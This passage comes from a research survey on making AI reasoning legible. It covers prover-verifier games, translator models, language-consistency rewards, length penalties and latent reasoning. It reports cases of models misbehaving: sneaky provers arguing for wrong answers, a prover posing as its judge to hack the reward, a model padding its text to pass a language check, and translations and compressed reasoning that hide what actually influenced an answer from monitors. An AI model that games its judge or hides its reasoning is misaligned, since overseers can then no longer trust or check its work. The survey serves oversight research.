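The experiment used one dataset of easy problems with fairly standard solutions. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the main setting, the mix of old and new solutions in the verifier's training data, for only one verifier size. They acknowledge that more tuning might improve other versions of the game. The tax could be larger on harder problems, because there is more to explain, or smaller, because careful explanation might prevent errors.

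The evidence from people is uneven. The main study, with 75 contractors, found that helpful solutions became easier to judge. The finding that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their judgments. The pilot also supplied the human ratings for the equal-sized verifier and for a version of the game that rewarded solutions only for being convincing.

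The method applies to fewer problems than the general aim of legibility does. It needs problems with known answers, because both the verifier and the prover learn from those answers. It also needs conclusions that someone can justify in words. People recognise faces easily, for example, but can seldom explain how they know whose face it is.

The most important caveat is that the prover wrote a single text as both its working and its explanation to the verifier. Someone solving a hard problem may try several approaches and abandon most of them, but a clear explanation leaves most of that out. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggest having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution.

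### Separating the solver from the translator

Kim and Lee tested that suggestion. They first trained a model, the solver, solely to get right answers. They then froze it and trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them.

This required changing the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues required the prover to be right on every problem, while Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the prover's correct solutions. A model that fails half its problems can still be checkable if a reader can tell which solutions are wrong.

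A helpful translator earned reward for a convincing solution that ended in the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which was also given the correct answer, earned reward for a convincing solution that ended in a wrong answer. When the solver was wrong, the helpful translator lost reward if its solution was unusually convincing. This penalty discouraged convincing arguments for wrong answers. As in the original game, the verifier and the translator trained in alternating rounds.

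The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a version of Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters. Kim and Lee tested them on 1,024 grade-school problems. They used the same problems to test their own reproduction of the original game, in which one model both solves and explains.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b before training | 9.6% |
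| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| The same solver's answers after translation | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and explain | 22.3% |

The 0.1-point difference between the solver and its translated answers is about one problem in 1,024. By this measure, the legibility tax has disappeared, whereas the joint method lost almost 35 points.

The close match in accuracy between the solver and the translator is less impressive than it looks, because the translator could copy the solver's final answer. Its prompt included that answer and an instruction to end with it. The difficult part is making the solution before the answer easier to check, and Kim and Lee did not test with people whether the translations were easier to check. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, and they published a few examples.

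One example shows that a shorter solution isn't necessarily clearer. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total, which is 168. After eight rounds, the helpful translator wrote that yesterday's figure was 42 and today's was 3 × 42 = 126, then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote the same working but gave the answer as 126, so the working doesn't help a reader choose between the two answers. The solver's original solution included the sum 42 + 126 = 168, which makes it easier to check than the helpful translator's version. One example can't show how common this is.

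The 22.3% for the joint method probably overstates the tax. The joint prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, while the translator was given a complete solution. Kim and Lee say the lack of prior reasoning could be another main cause of the gap. They also stopped the joint training at round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores, whereas the translator trained for eight rounds. A fairer comparison would let the joint prover reason privately before writing its proof.

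The models were small and several years old by 2026, and the starting model could solve fewer than one problem in ten. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well the split would work for a model whose reasoning is hard for people to follow because the problem is hard.

Splitting the work also means that someone has to train the translator and verifier, and that the system writes twice as much text per problem if the translation is as long as the original solution. A developer could reduce the extra text by translating only the solutions that somebody intends to check.

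### What a translated solution leaves out

Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends in the same answer as the solver's solution. This is much weaker than faithfulness to the computation that produced the answer. The translator's prompt asked it to use the solver's reasoning, but its reward would have been the same for any other convincing route to the same answer.

For a mathematical problem, it may not matter whether the written solution shows how the model found the answer, because a valid proof establishes its conclusion either way. Kirchner and colleagues therefore distinguish legibility from explainability. A legible solution lets a reader verify the answer, while an explanation describes the model's reasoning, whether or not that reasoning was right.

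The difference matters when people want to know why a system acted as it did. Farquhar and colleagues' loan agent, for example, based its decisions on nationality. A translator could have justified many of those decisions from the applicants' finances, and each justification might have passed a check. A supervisor who read only the translations would have had no reason to suspect discrimination.

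Even a model's original working can have this problem, as *State over Tokens* (2025) points out and as Claude's account of carrying the 1 showed. Checking an explanation against a program doesn't necessarily prevent it. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained models to include claims in their reasoning that matched a checking program's output. In a test with computer code, the claims matched 98.6% of the time, but the surrounding explanations described unrelated algorithms.

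Separating the solver from the translator may help oversight. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a chain of thought to look good may teach a model to hide its intentions, and a separate translator removes the need for such training. A supervisor could then read the solver's unpolished reasoning for signs of misconduct and use the translation to check the answer. This works only if the solver's reasoning remains readable, but in their experiment, training for correctness alone made it unreadable.

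### Translation when the checker cannot be fooled

Formal mathematics allows a stronger version of the split, because the proof checker Lean can replace the fallible verifier. Provers rewarded only for proofs that Lean accepts have the same weakness as the correctness-only baseline. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes these provers' proofs as correct but excessively long and inscrutable. One proof of a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was 4,357 lines long, sixteen times the length of an ordinary written proof.

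Gu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite such proofs. They rewarded it in proportion to how much it shortened a proof, but only if Lean accepted the result. Training didn't require a sneaky opponent, because Lean rejects invalid proofs however persuasive they are. Rewriting also couldn't reduce the number of theorems proved, because the system kept the original proof whenever a rewrite failed.

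Repeated rewriting shortened the average proof from 334 to 75 tokens on miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and from 1,468 to 811 on harder problems from the Putnam competition. This took extra computation, because each proof went through eight rounds of rewriting, with 64 attempts in each of the first six and 1,024 in each of the last two, for a total of 2,432 attempts. The shortened proofs may offset part of that computation. Lean checked 28% of them at least one and a half times as fast as the originals, and a model trained on shortened proofs did about 2% better on miniF2F than one trained on the originals.

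Length is only a rough measure of readability, and Gu and colleagues didn't test whether people understood the new proofs better. *Lean Refactor* (2026) points out that shorter proofs may rely on more powerful automated commands, which take Lean longer to run. These commands can also hide the steps a reader wants to see. Long proofs remained the hardest to shorten, although they need it most.

### Private reasoning and a public solution

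A single model can also keep its reasoning separate from the solution it presents. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried this at Google DeepMind with competition-style mathematics. Their prover, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoned privately and then wrote a visible solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solution without seeing the reasoning. Unlike the verifier in the original game, the judge was not trained further, and the reward did not use the correct answers.

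The prover soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments in which it posed as the judge and declared its solution correct. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained such comments. The prover's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

Kenton and colleagues then also used the same model as a critic, which was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy didn't collapse after its peak.

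| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Rewards for correct answers | 77.3% |

Training with a critic scored 2.6 points lower than training on correct answers, a much smaller gap than the 20 points in the original experiment. The gap isn't a legibility tax, because only one of the two methods had access to the correct answers and nobody measured whether the solutions were easier for people to follow. The result does show that training against a weaker judge can come close to answer-based training when the model can reason privately. Training with the critic was also slower, since half of each batch went to the critic and the learning rate had to be four times lower.

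In another test without a critic, Kenton and colleagues told the prover to write its visible solution in numbered steps of limited length. Accuracy peaked lower than with the judge alone, then fell rapidly. They speculate that the format diverted capacity from the mathematics. But the prover's private reasoning was unrestricted, so the format may instead have made the judge easier to fool.

The critic didn't always help the judge for the right reasons. It sometimes quibbled about the wording of a problem, and with an even weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution. When its comments had no length limit, it won almost every exchange because the judge favoured long arguments. Letting the prover reply largely made up for the weaker judge, although the prover also wrote in capital letters and made accusations.

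### Whether a small model can stand in for a person

A clear solution can't make up for knowledge that the checker lacks. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one untrained model questions another before accepting or rejecting its answer. The method worked well on graduate-level chemistry and physics questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, the verdicts were close to chance because the verifier didn't know enough to challenge the prover. The original game may have failed with the smallest verifier for a similar reason.

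Human checkers also make mistakes, and these may differ from the mistakes small models make. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of claims about little-known science and technology. Reading the debates raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. The AI judges had less to gain because they started with much higher accuracy, but the same arguments still affected readers differently.

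A prover trained against a small model could learn to write solutions that small models can check more easily than people can. Kirchner and colleagues found that the training also made solutions easier for people to check, but their readers already understood grade-school mathematics. Developers would need to test the solutions on people again for material that readers don't know well.

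## Requiring one language or full sentences in a model's reasoning

The prover-verifier game made solutions readable by training a model against a checker. Developers can also constrain the reasoning directly, by requiring one language or by discouraging the clipped style that models adopt when extra words reduce their reward. These rules take much less compute to apply because a program can enforce them by counting words.

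### DeepSeek's language consistency reward

In *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward for keeping to one language is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. If the target is English, a chain of thought with 900 English words and 100 Chinese words earns 0.9. DeepSeek added this number directly to the other rewards. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a model that reasons entirely outside the target language and answers correctly gets the same total reward as one that reasons entirely in the target language and answers incorrectly.

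The language reward has the most influence on questions that the model always gets right. Without it, 16 correct attempts would all have an advantage of zero. With it, if half the attempts are 98% English and half are 100%, the mean language reward is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the attempts get advantages of −1 and +1. A difference of two words in a hundred therefore produces a strong push towards English.

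To measure the effect on performance, DeepSeek trained a model with 7 billion parameters with and without the reward. This model had started from the same example data as R1 and also tended to mix languages. Without the reward, it mixed languages more and more as training went on. With the reward, it kept to one language throughout and scored about the same in mathematics but slightly lower in coding. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding score because people prefer readable text. The comparison covers one small model and two kinds of task, so the effect on the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, could be different.

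### Blocking the other language

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, found a larger cost. They tested QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on MATH500, the 500 competition problems that Lightman and colleagues used. When the problems were in Chinese, the model mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers and switched about seven times per problem. A related model trained on human-written answers and human preferences mixed languages in 8.8% of its answers to the Chinese problems. When the problems were in English, QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages in 0.6% of its answers.

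Some of the switches have an obvious use. For example, the English word "undefined" is one token with a clear mathematical meaning, while the Chinese alternatives take two tokens each and are more ambiguous. At other times, the model switched languages completely when it was stuck, and often still failed to solve the problem.

Li and colleagues then blocked all English words while the model worked on the Chinese problems. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems out of 500. But the same restriction raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. The researchers suggest that the model had seen many such questions in Chinese and reasoned about them better in Chinese, but switched to English by default.

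They also trained a small network to predict from the model's internal state whether a language switch would help. Blocking the switches it predicted would hurt and forcing the ones it predicted would help raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 points on the exam questions, though the gains varied a lot between test sets. If the network's predictions are right, banning language mixing removes helpful switches along with harmful ones.

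The 5.6-point loss probably overstates how much a language requirement reduces accuracy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that blocking words may itself reduce accuracy. If a model is about to write "Cauchy-Schwarz" and the term is blocked, it has to continue with something less probable, and the rest of its reasoning builds on that. DeepSeek's reward let the model adapt during training, which may be why its performance fell so little.

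### Restricting a model to a language it reasons well in

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) surveyed mixing in 15 languages. Mixing was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, and it increased with the question's difficulty. Final answers usually stayed in the language of the question, as one would expect if training rewards the answer and does not constrain the reasoning.

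Wang and colleagues also restricted the scripts that models could use. They tested three models trained on R1's outputs with Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. For puzzles in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, forcing the models to reason in Latin or Chinese characters raised accuracy. For Hindi, switching to the Latin script raised accuracy by at least 44% in relative terms and at best more than doubled it. Forcing the models to use the script of the question gave the lowest accuracy. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing only one, so these models didn't need to mix scripts.

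In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the restriction during training. They taught two small models to answer Korean questions by imitating a larger model's reasoning. One version of each model learned from English reasoning, one from Korean, and one from a mixture that was mostly English but kept names, quotations and key terms in Korean.

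| Model | Language of reasoning | Korean language and culture | Mathematics | Korean exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | English | 50.3 | 48.1 | 52.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Korean | 40.6 | 25.6 | 42.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Mixed | 54.9 | 55.8 | 53.0 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B | English | 66.2 | 60.5 | 64.0 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B | Korean | 67.2 | 31.8 | 53.4 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B | Mixed | 74.6 | 57.4 | 64.4 |

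Reasoning only in Korean roughly halved the mathematics scores. Reasoning only in English did much less harm. Compared with the mixture, it scored less than a point lower on the exam questions and, in the Kanana model, 3 points higher on mathematics. Its clearest disadvantage was on language and culture, where Son and colleagues found that models mistranslated the question and then drifted away from it. Each score comes from a single test run, so the small differences may be noise. The larger model that wrote the examples may also have reasoned less well in Korean, in which case the Korean versions learned from worse material.

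### Mixing as a symptom of difficulty

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, concluded that mixing languages harms reasoning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on fewer than 5,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles, and Chinese words began to appear in its English responses. Responses containing certain foreign words generally earned lower rewards than those without them, so the researchers recommended penalizing language mixing.

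Xie and colleagues compared finished responses without preventing the model from switching languages, so puzzle difficulty could explain why mixed-language responses scored lower. Models are more likely to get hard puzzles wrong, and Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found more mixing on harder problems. Responses containing the word "recheck" also scored lower, and Xie and colleagues suggest that the word signals a model's uncertainty. A stray Chinese word could also be a sign of uncertainty, in which case removing it would not improve accuracy.

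In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) analyzed about 7,000 responses, controlling for difficulty, language and overall model ability. Switches that used the right word for the meaning were associated with correct answers, and erratic switching with wrong ones. How natural the switches sounded made no difference. In a larger collection of more than 80,000 responses, correct answers were more common when the reasoning was mostly in English and less common when it switched very frequently. These are correlations, but they fit both sides of the dispute, since borrowing a precise term and switching erratically between languages would both count as mixing.

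Much of the remaining disagreement concerns which language the model has to use. Accuracy fell when Li and colleagues kept a model from using English, in which it had probably learned a great deal of mathematics. Wang and colleagues improved accuracy by moving models from Hindi to a script they handled better. Requiring models to reason in English should therefore do little harm to accuracy on English questions, where QwQ-32B-Preview hardly ever switched languages anyway.

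Requiring English during training may limit how much a model improves. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions in ten languages. One version always responded in English. The other made five attempts at each question, four in randomly chosen languages and one with no language specified. Across four sets of English test questions, the second version averaged 70.6% and the English-only version 66.8%. *ExpLang* (2026) also reports that, for the same computation, training produces larger gains when a model can choose its thinking language than when it must use English.

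Wu and colleagues instructed the model to use a single language in most attempts, so the benefit seems to come from variety between attempts and not to require mixing languages within an attempt. A developer could keep that variety in training and still require each chain of thought to stay in one language, though readers would need translations of some of them.

### Languages with little training data

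Performance drops much more when the model knows the required language poorly. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes results from M-Thinker, a method that rewards a response only if its reasoning and answer pass a language check. M-Thinker also uses a judge model to reward reasoning that agrees with the model's own reasoning in English. The models kept to Swahili, but their accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 14.0% to between 2.1% and 3.7%.

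Prompting can have a similar effect without training. According to *LANG* (2026), one prompting method raised the share of a 3-billion-parameter model's reasoning that stayed in the question's language from 23.3% to 85.1%, but lowered its accuracy by 11.3%. *LANG* instead trains models with hints in the target language, and reports nearly perfect consistency without the usual loss of accuracy. The accuracy a model loses by reasoning in a language it is weak in therefore depends partly on how much help it gets in learning to do so.

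Models can also exploit a crude language check. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that M-Thinker often produced reasoning full of English and Chinese words that still passed as the target language. The check gave the whole response a single pass or fail, so the model could add enough target-language words to pass and do its actual reasoning in its stronger languages. DeepSeek's reward is harder to exploit this way because every foreign word lowers it, but a model could still raise its share of target-language words by adding filler.

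*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which concerns reasoning in Greek, points out that measuring reasoning length in tokens can exaggerate the loss in performance. Language models typically split Greek words into more tokens than English ones, so the same token limit leaves room for fewer words of reasoning. The paper recommends setting limits in words when comparing languages. It also argues that readable reasoning is what the model is meant to provide to Greek-speaking users, so reasoning in English that they can't follow is a defect. On that view, some loss of accuracy is acceptable, much as DeepSeek decided for R1.

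### Paying a model to write less

The closest evidence on full sentences comes from training models to reason more briefly. Long reasoning is expensive, so developers often reward models for reaching the right answer in fewer tokens. This reward penalizes extra tokens whether they are padding or part of a step that a reader needs.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured what this training removes. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with eight attempts at each question. A right answer earned 1 point. If all eight attempts were right, every attempt longer than the median also lost

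(its length − median length) / (longest length − median length).

Suppose the median is 800 tokens and the longest attempt is 1,600. An attempt of 1,200 tokens loses half a point, and the longest loses the whole point, so it scores no higher than a wrong answer. Attempts at or below the median lose nothing. But as the model's answers get shorter, the median falls, so the penalty keeps favoring shorter answers.

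A language model then scored the chains of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage, using Emmons and colleagues' instructions. Anwar and colleagues combined each chain's two scores by taking the square root of their product. The table shows averages on GPQA-Diamond, a harder selection of 198 questions, and accuracy on two other tests. The last column gives the results after further training to restore the missing steps.

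| Measure | Before compression | After compression | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length of reasoning, in tokens | 881 | 261 | 384 |
| Coverage | 3.670 | 3.235 | 3.448 |
| Legibility and coverage combined | 3.794 | 3.480 | 3.657 |
| Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond | 50.4% | 44.3% | 46.6% |
| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro (exam questions in 14 subjects) | 78.6% | 75.5% | 76.7% |
| Accuracy on AIME | 77.9% | 58.8% | 64.2% |

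Compression removed 70% of the tokens and mostly hurt coverage. Steps were missing, but the remaining text was still fairly easy to follow. Coverage averaged 3.235 and the combined score averaged 3.480, so legibility must have averaged at least 3.7. On a question about a hydrogen atom that loses energy in two stages, the compressed reasoning included the rule that allows three possible intermediate states, but continued with only one. After recovery training, the reasoning included all three and gave each a probability of one third.

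The model lost accuracy as well as coverage. On AIME it lost about a quarter of its correct answers and its reasoning became roughly half as long, though Anwar and colleagues call the effect on performance slight. Long mathematical problems need written intermediate results, which probably explains why accuracy fell most on them. In this case the developer gave up some readability and some accuracy in exchange for less computation, rather than trading one for the other.

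### Restoring the missing steps

The recovery training rewards a chain of thought for having high mutual information with the output that follows it. Here, mutual information measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the question. If the model would give the same answer whichever chain of thought it had written, a reader learns nothing about that answer from the reasoning.

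To estimate this, the method samples several chains of thought for one question, each with its output. It then calculates how probable the model finds an output after its own chain of thought and after each of the others. For a one-token output, the reward is

log(probability after its own reasoning / average probability after all the sampled reasoning).

Suppose an output's probability is 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average of the four is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3) ≈ 0.98. If all four probabilities were 0.8, the reward would be zero. For longer outputs, the reward is divided by the output's length. The method doesn't require correct answers or judgments of the text, and it concentrates on the least informative chains of thought.

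A model could cheat by learning a private code in which odd phrases stand for particular answers. The training therefore also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought, so existing words tend to keep their meaning. Without this penalty, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell to 27.4%, and the combined score was lower than before recovery began.

Training with the penalty recovered 56.3% of the loss in the combined score on GPQA-Diamond and kept 80.2% of the token savings. On MMLU-Pro it recovered 42.4% and kept 82.2%, but on AIME it recovered only 23.6% and kept 72.5%. Accuracy rose on all three tests but remained below its original level, by almost 14 points on AIME. Scores from two other language models used as judges showed similar improvements on GPQA-Diamond, but Anwar and colleagues didn't test whether people found the reasoning easier to use.

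Rewarding longer reasoning also worked. On GPQA-Diamond it raised the combined score to 3.702, above the 3.657 from the mutual-information method, but the reasoning averaged 754 tokens instead of 515. On AIME, the length reward gave a larger improvement even per added token. The mutual-information method therefore saves computation on some tasks, but a developer who can accept longer reasoning may not need it.

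Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to the original, uncompressed model. On GPQA-Diamond, the strongest version raised the combined score only slightly, from 3.794 to 3.844, because the original model already scored close to the maximum. The median chain of thought became 44% longer, and accuracy fell by 0.8 points. On AIME, accuracy rose by 2.9 points, or 7 attempts out of 240. The main drawback of the extra readability was therefore the added computation.

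### When shorter reasoning is still useful

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three kinds of length pressure on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The first method cut off responses that exceeded a fixed limit. The second gave the model a target length in the prompt and penalised departures from it. The third rewarded responses for being shorter than others to the same problem.

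Faithfulness was measured by how much a chain of thought helped other models predict the model's answers to similar questions. Faithfulness fell in 11 of 15 settings, but mostly because the models had become less consistent. Before training, one model's reasoning cited glucose as the main factor in its diabetes predictions, and the model answered "yes" for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range. After training with a 1,000-token target, its reasoning still emphasised glucose, but the model also answered "yes" in about a quarter of its attempts for patients with normal glucose. Longer explanations wouldn't have made those answers predictable.

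Shortening the text did not always have this effect. In one 8-billion-parameter model, rewarding the shorter responses cut the reasoning by 65% and slightly improved other models' predictions. The fixed limit cut the same model's reasoning by 42% without making it less informative. A limit affects only the responses that would exceed it, whereas a target of 512 tokens affects nearly all responses.

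Heavy compression removed some information a supervisor would want. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added misleading remarks to medical questions, such as a claim that most doctors choose a particular wrong answer. The original models often gave the remark as a reason for their answer. Some models trained toward a 512-token target gave the same wrong answer but presented only a clinical argument for it. For one model, a score for how well a monitor could detect the remark's influence fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The loss depended more on how much training had shortened the reasoning than on its final length.

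Length penalties can also conflict with a language requirement. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues in which penalizing word count led models to reason in Chinese. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a simple word counter would have missed most of the text.

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) presents REMUL, a method that rewards a model for reasoning that other models can follow and adds training on correct answers to protect accuracy. The reasoning became shorter and more direct, and both legibility and accuracy improved on a range of reasoning tests. Some developers avoid rewarding reasoning for looking good because this can make it less truthful. With REMUL, however, three measures of faithfulness also improved, including how often the model acknowledged using a hint.

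## Reasoning inside the network instead of in text: what experiments show it gains

Language rules and length penalties change what a model writes, but the model still passes its intermediate results through text. If text limits how well models reason, a model that reasons in its internal numerical states should do better, and that improvement is part of what developers give up by keeping reasoning readable. Researchers have built such models in two main ways. In one design, the network receives its own internal vector as input where a word would normally go. In the other, it runs the same layers several times before producing each word.

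### Feeding back a vector instead of a word

An ordinary language model converts each token into a vector and passes it through its layers to produce another vector, the final hidden state. From this it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one, whose vector becomes the next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design called Coconut, from "Chain of Continuous Thought". In Coconut, a marker after the question switches the model into a latent mode, where it skips the choice of a token and uses each final hidden state directly as the next input. After a set number of these "continuous thoughts", a second marker returns the model to ordinary text for the answer.

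Nobody has examples of good continuous thoughts for a model to imitate, so Hao and colleagues started from written solutions. They first trained the model to write every step. They then replaced the first written step with one or two continuous thoughts, later the first two steps, and so on until only thoughts and the answer remained. At each stage, they scored the model only on the remaining text. A thought therefore doesn't have to encode the step it replaced, as long as it makes the rest of the solution easier to predict.

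During training, a solution with six thoughts takes seven successive passes through the network instead of the one pass a written solution needs. *AI 2027* guesses that this inefficiency had kept developers from adopting neuralese.

### Arithmetic and logic puzzles

Hao and colleagues tested the design on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The tests included GSM8K, the collection of grade-school word problems, and ProsQA, a set of puzzles they made up. Each puzzle has about three dozen statements, such as "Every terpus is a brimpus," and a question, such as whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. Guessing would get half of the puzzles right.

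| How the model was trained to answer | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Writing every step | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's training stages, with identical placeholder tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Coconut's training stages, with nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Continuous thoughts, without the stages that use written steps | 14.4% | 76.1% |
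| Answering at once, without ever seeing written steps | 16.5% | 76.7% |

Written steps beat Coconut's vectors on GSM8K by almost nine points, even though a token has a tiny fraction of a vector's raw capacity. In the table's other rows, gradually removing the written steps without replacing them raised accuracy from 16.5% to 21.6%. Placeholder tokens, which give the network more positions to compute in but don't feed results back to its first layer, raised it to 24.1%. Coconut's continuous thoughts added another ten points, so the vectors do seem to carry useful results.

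Coconut took about a third as long per problem as written reasoning, 0.09 seconds instead of 0.26. When Hao and colleagues trained text models to skip some of their steps to save tokens, accuracy fell quickly, so Coconut did better when few tokens were available for reasoning. The written steps in this experiment were bare equations such as 4 − 2 = 2, and full sentences would have taken even longer.

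On ProsQA, Coconut scored almost 20 points higher than reasoning in text. Hao and colleagues attribute this to a kind of search. To see what a thought contained, they made the model write its next step after one or two thoughts and recorded the probabilities. In one puzzle, the most probable next step after one thought was "lempus", at 0.33. After two thoughts it was "rorpus", at 0.87, which lies on a different branch. The model had kept several branches open, whereas a model that writes its reasoning has to name one and may be unable to switch later.

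The table casts doubt on this explanation. The version with placeholder tokens scored 96.6%, and the version that removed the steps without replacing them scored 95.5%, although neither had continuous thoughts in which to store the branches. Nearly all of Coconut's advantage on ProsQA therefore came from the training stages. The text model was also a weak baseline, because it learned from solutions that contained no wrong turns. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 write down a wrong turn and go back, which would probably help in a puzzle like this.

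The gains shrank in larger models. Compared with answering without written reasoning, Coconut raised accuracy on GSM8K from 26.0% to 31.7% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and from 42.2% to 43.6% in one with 8 billion. Hao and colleagues suggest that extensive training on language makes it harder for a model to switch to latent reasoning. If so, developers might need to introduce latent reasoning much earlier in training, which would make it more expensive to try.

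Later work casts some doubt on whether Coconut needs written solutions. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained models on gradually harder problems, using only the answers to guide them. The models did at least as well as earlier continuous-thought methods that need intermediate steps on three tasks: deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones, deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, and adding long numbers. All three tasks have an obvious scale of difficulty, which general reasoning lacks.

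Research on this design has also been limited to small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies Coconut and a successor called CODI in models of up to 4 billion parameters. In CODI, a model learns to match the internal states of another model that reasons in text. There is still no public evidence from these methods that continuous thoughts beat good written reasoning in a large general-purpose model.

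### Running the same layers again

Coconut still adds one position to the sequence for every thought, just as reasoning in text adds one for every token. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, does its extra computation at the same position, so the context doesn't grow (*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, 2026).

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has three parts: a prelude *P* of two layers, a core *R* of four and a coda *C* of two. For an input *x*, the model computes

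*e* = *P*(*x*),

*s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁) for *i* = 1, …, *r*,

next-token probabilities = *C*(*s*ᵣ).

The starting state *s*₀ is random noise. Each pass through the core refines the state using the encoded input *e*, and after *r* passes the coda turns the result into a prediction. With 32 passes, the model's eight layers give an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of passes randomly during training so that a user could later choose how many to run for each token.

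In the first large training run, the internal states for all the tokens became the same. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous pass, so it predicted text no better with 32 passes than with one. A different arrangement of the layers and a much lower learning rate solved both problems.

To isolate the effect of looping, Geiping and colleagues trained a second model with the same layers and on the same data, but with only one pass through the core. The table compares the two models after 180 billion tokens of training.

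| Test | One pass | 32 passes |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, with written reasoning | 2.2% | 10.2% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 37.3% | 48.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (hard school science questions) | 27.0% | 29.2% |
| SciQ (mostly recall of science facts) | 73.2% | 80.6% |

Geiping and colleagues say that looping helps most on harder tasks. The GSM8K results support this, but the looped model's lead was larger on SciQ than on the harder ARC-Challenge, where both models scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing.

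The twins had the same size and data, but the looped one used far more computation, applying 132 layers to each token instead of eight. The experiment therefore doesn't show that looping is a better use of computation. Geiping and colleagues put their model's training computation close to that of an ordinary transformer with 32 billion parameters. OLMo-2, an ordinary open model with 7 billion parameters, allows a rough comparison at equal computation. It trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the looped model trained on 0.8 trillion. Multiplying parameters by tokens, with the looped model counted as 32 billion parameters, gives 28 × 10²¹ for OLMo-2 and about 26 × 10²¹ for the looped model. OLMo-2 got 66.2% on GSM8K and the finished looped model got 42.1%. This gap doesn't show that looping is worse, because OLMo-2's developers also had better data and a more polished training procedure.

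The finished looped model did best when looping was combined with written reasoning. It scored 38.1% on GSM8K when given only the question, and 42.1% when the prompt also contained eight worked examples with written reasoning, though the examples may have helped in other ways too. The study did not include a comparable model trained to use the same extra computation for written reasoning, so it can't show how much performance is lost by requiring readable steps.

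### Looped models since then

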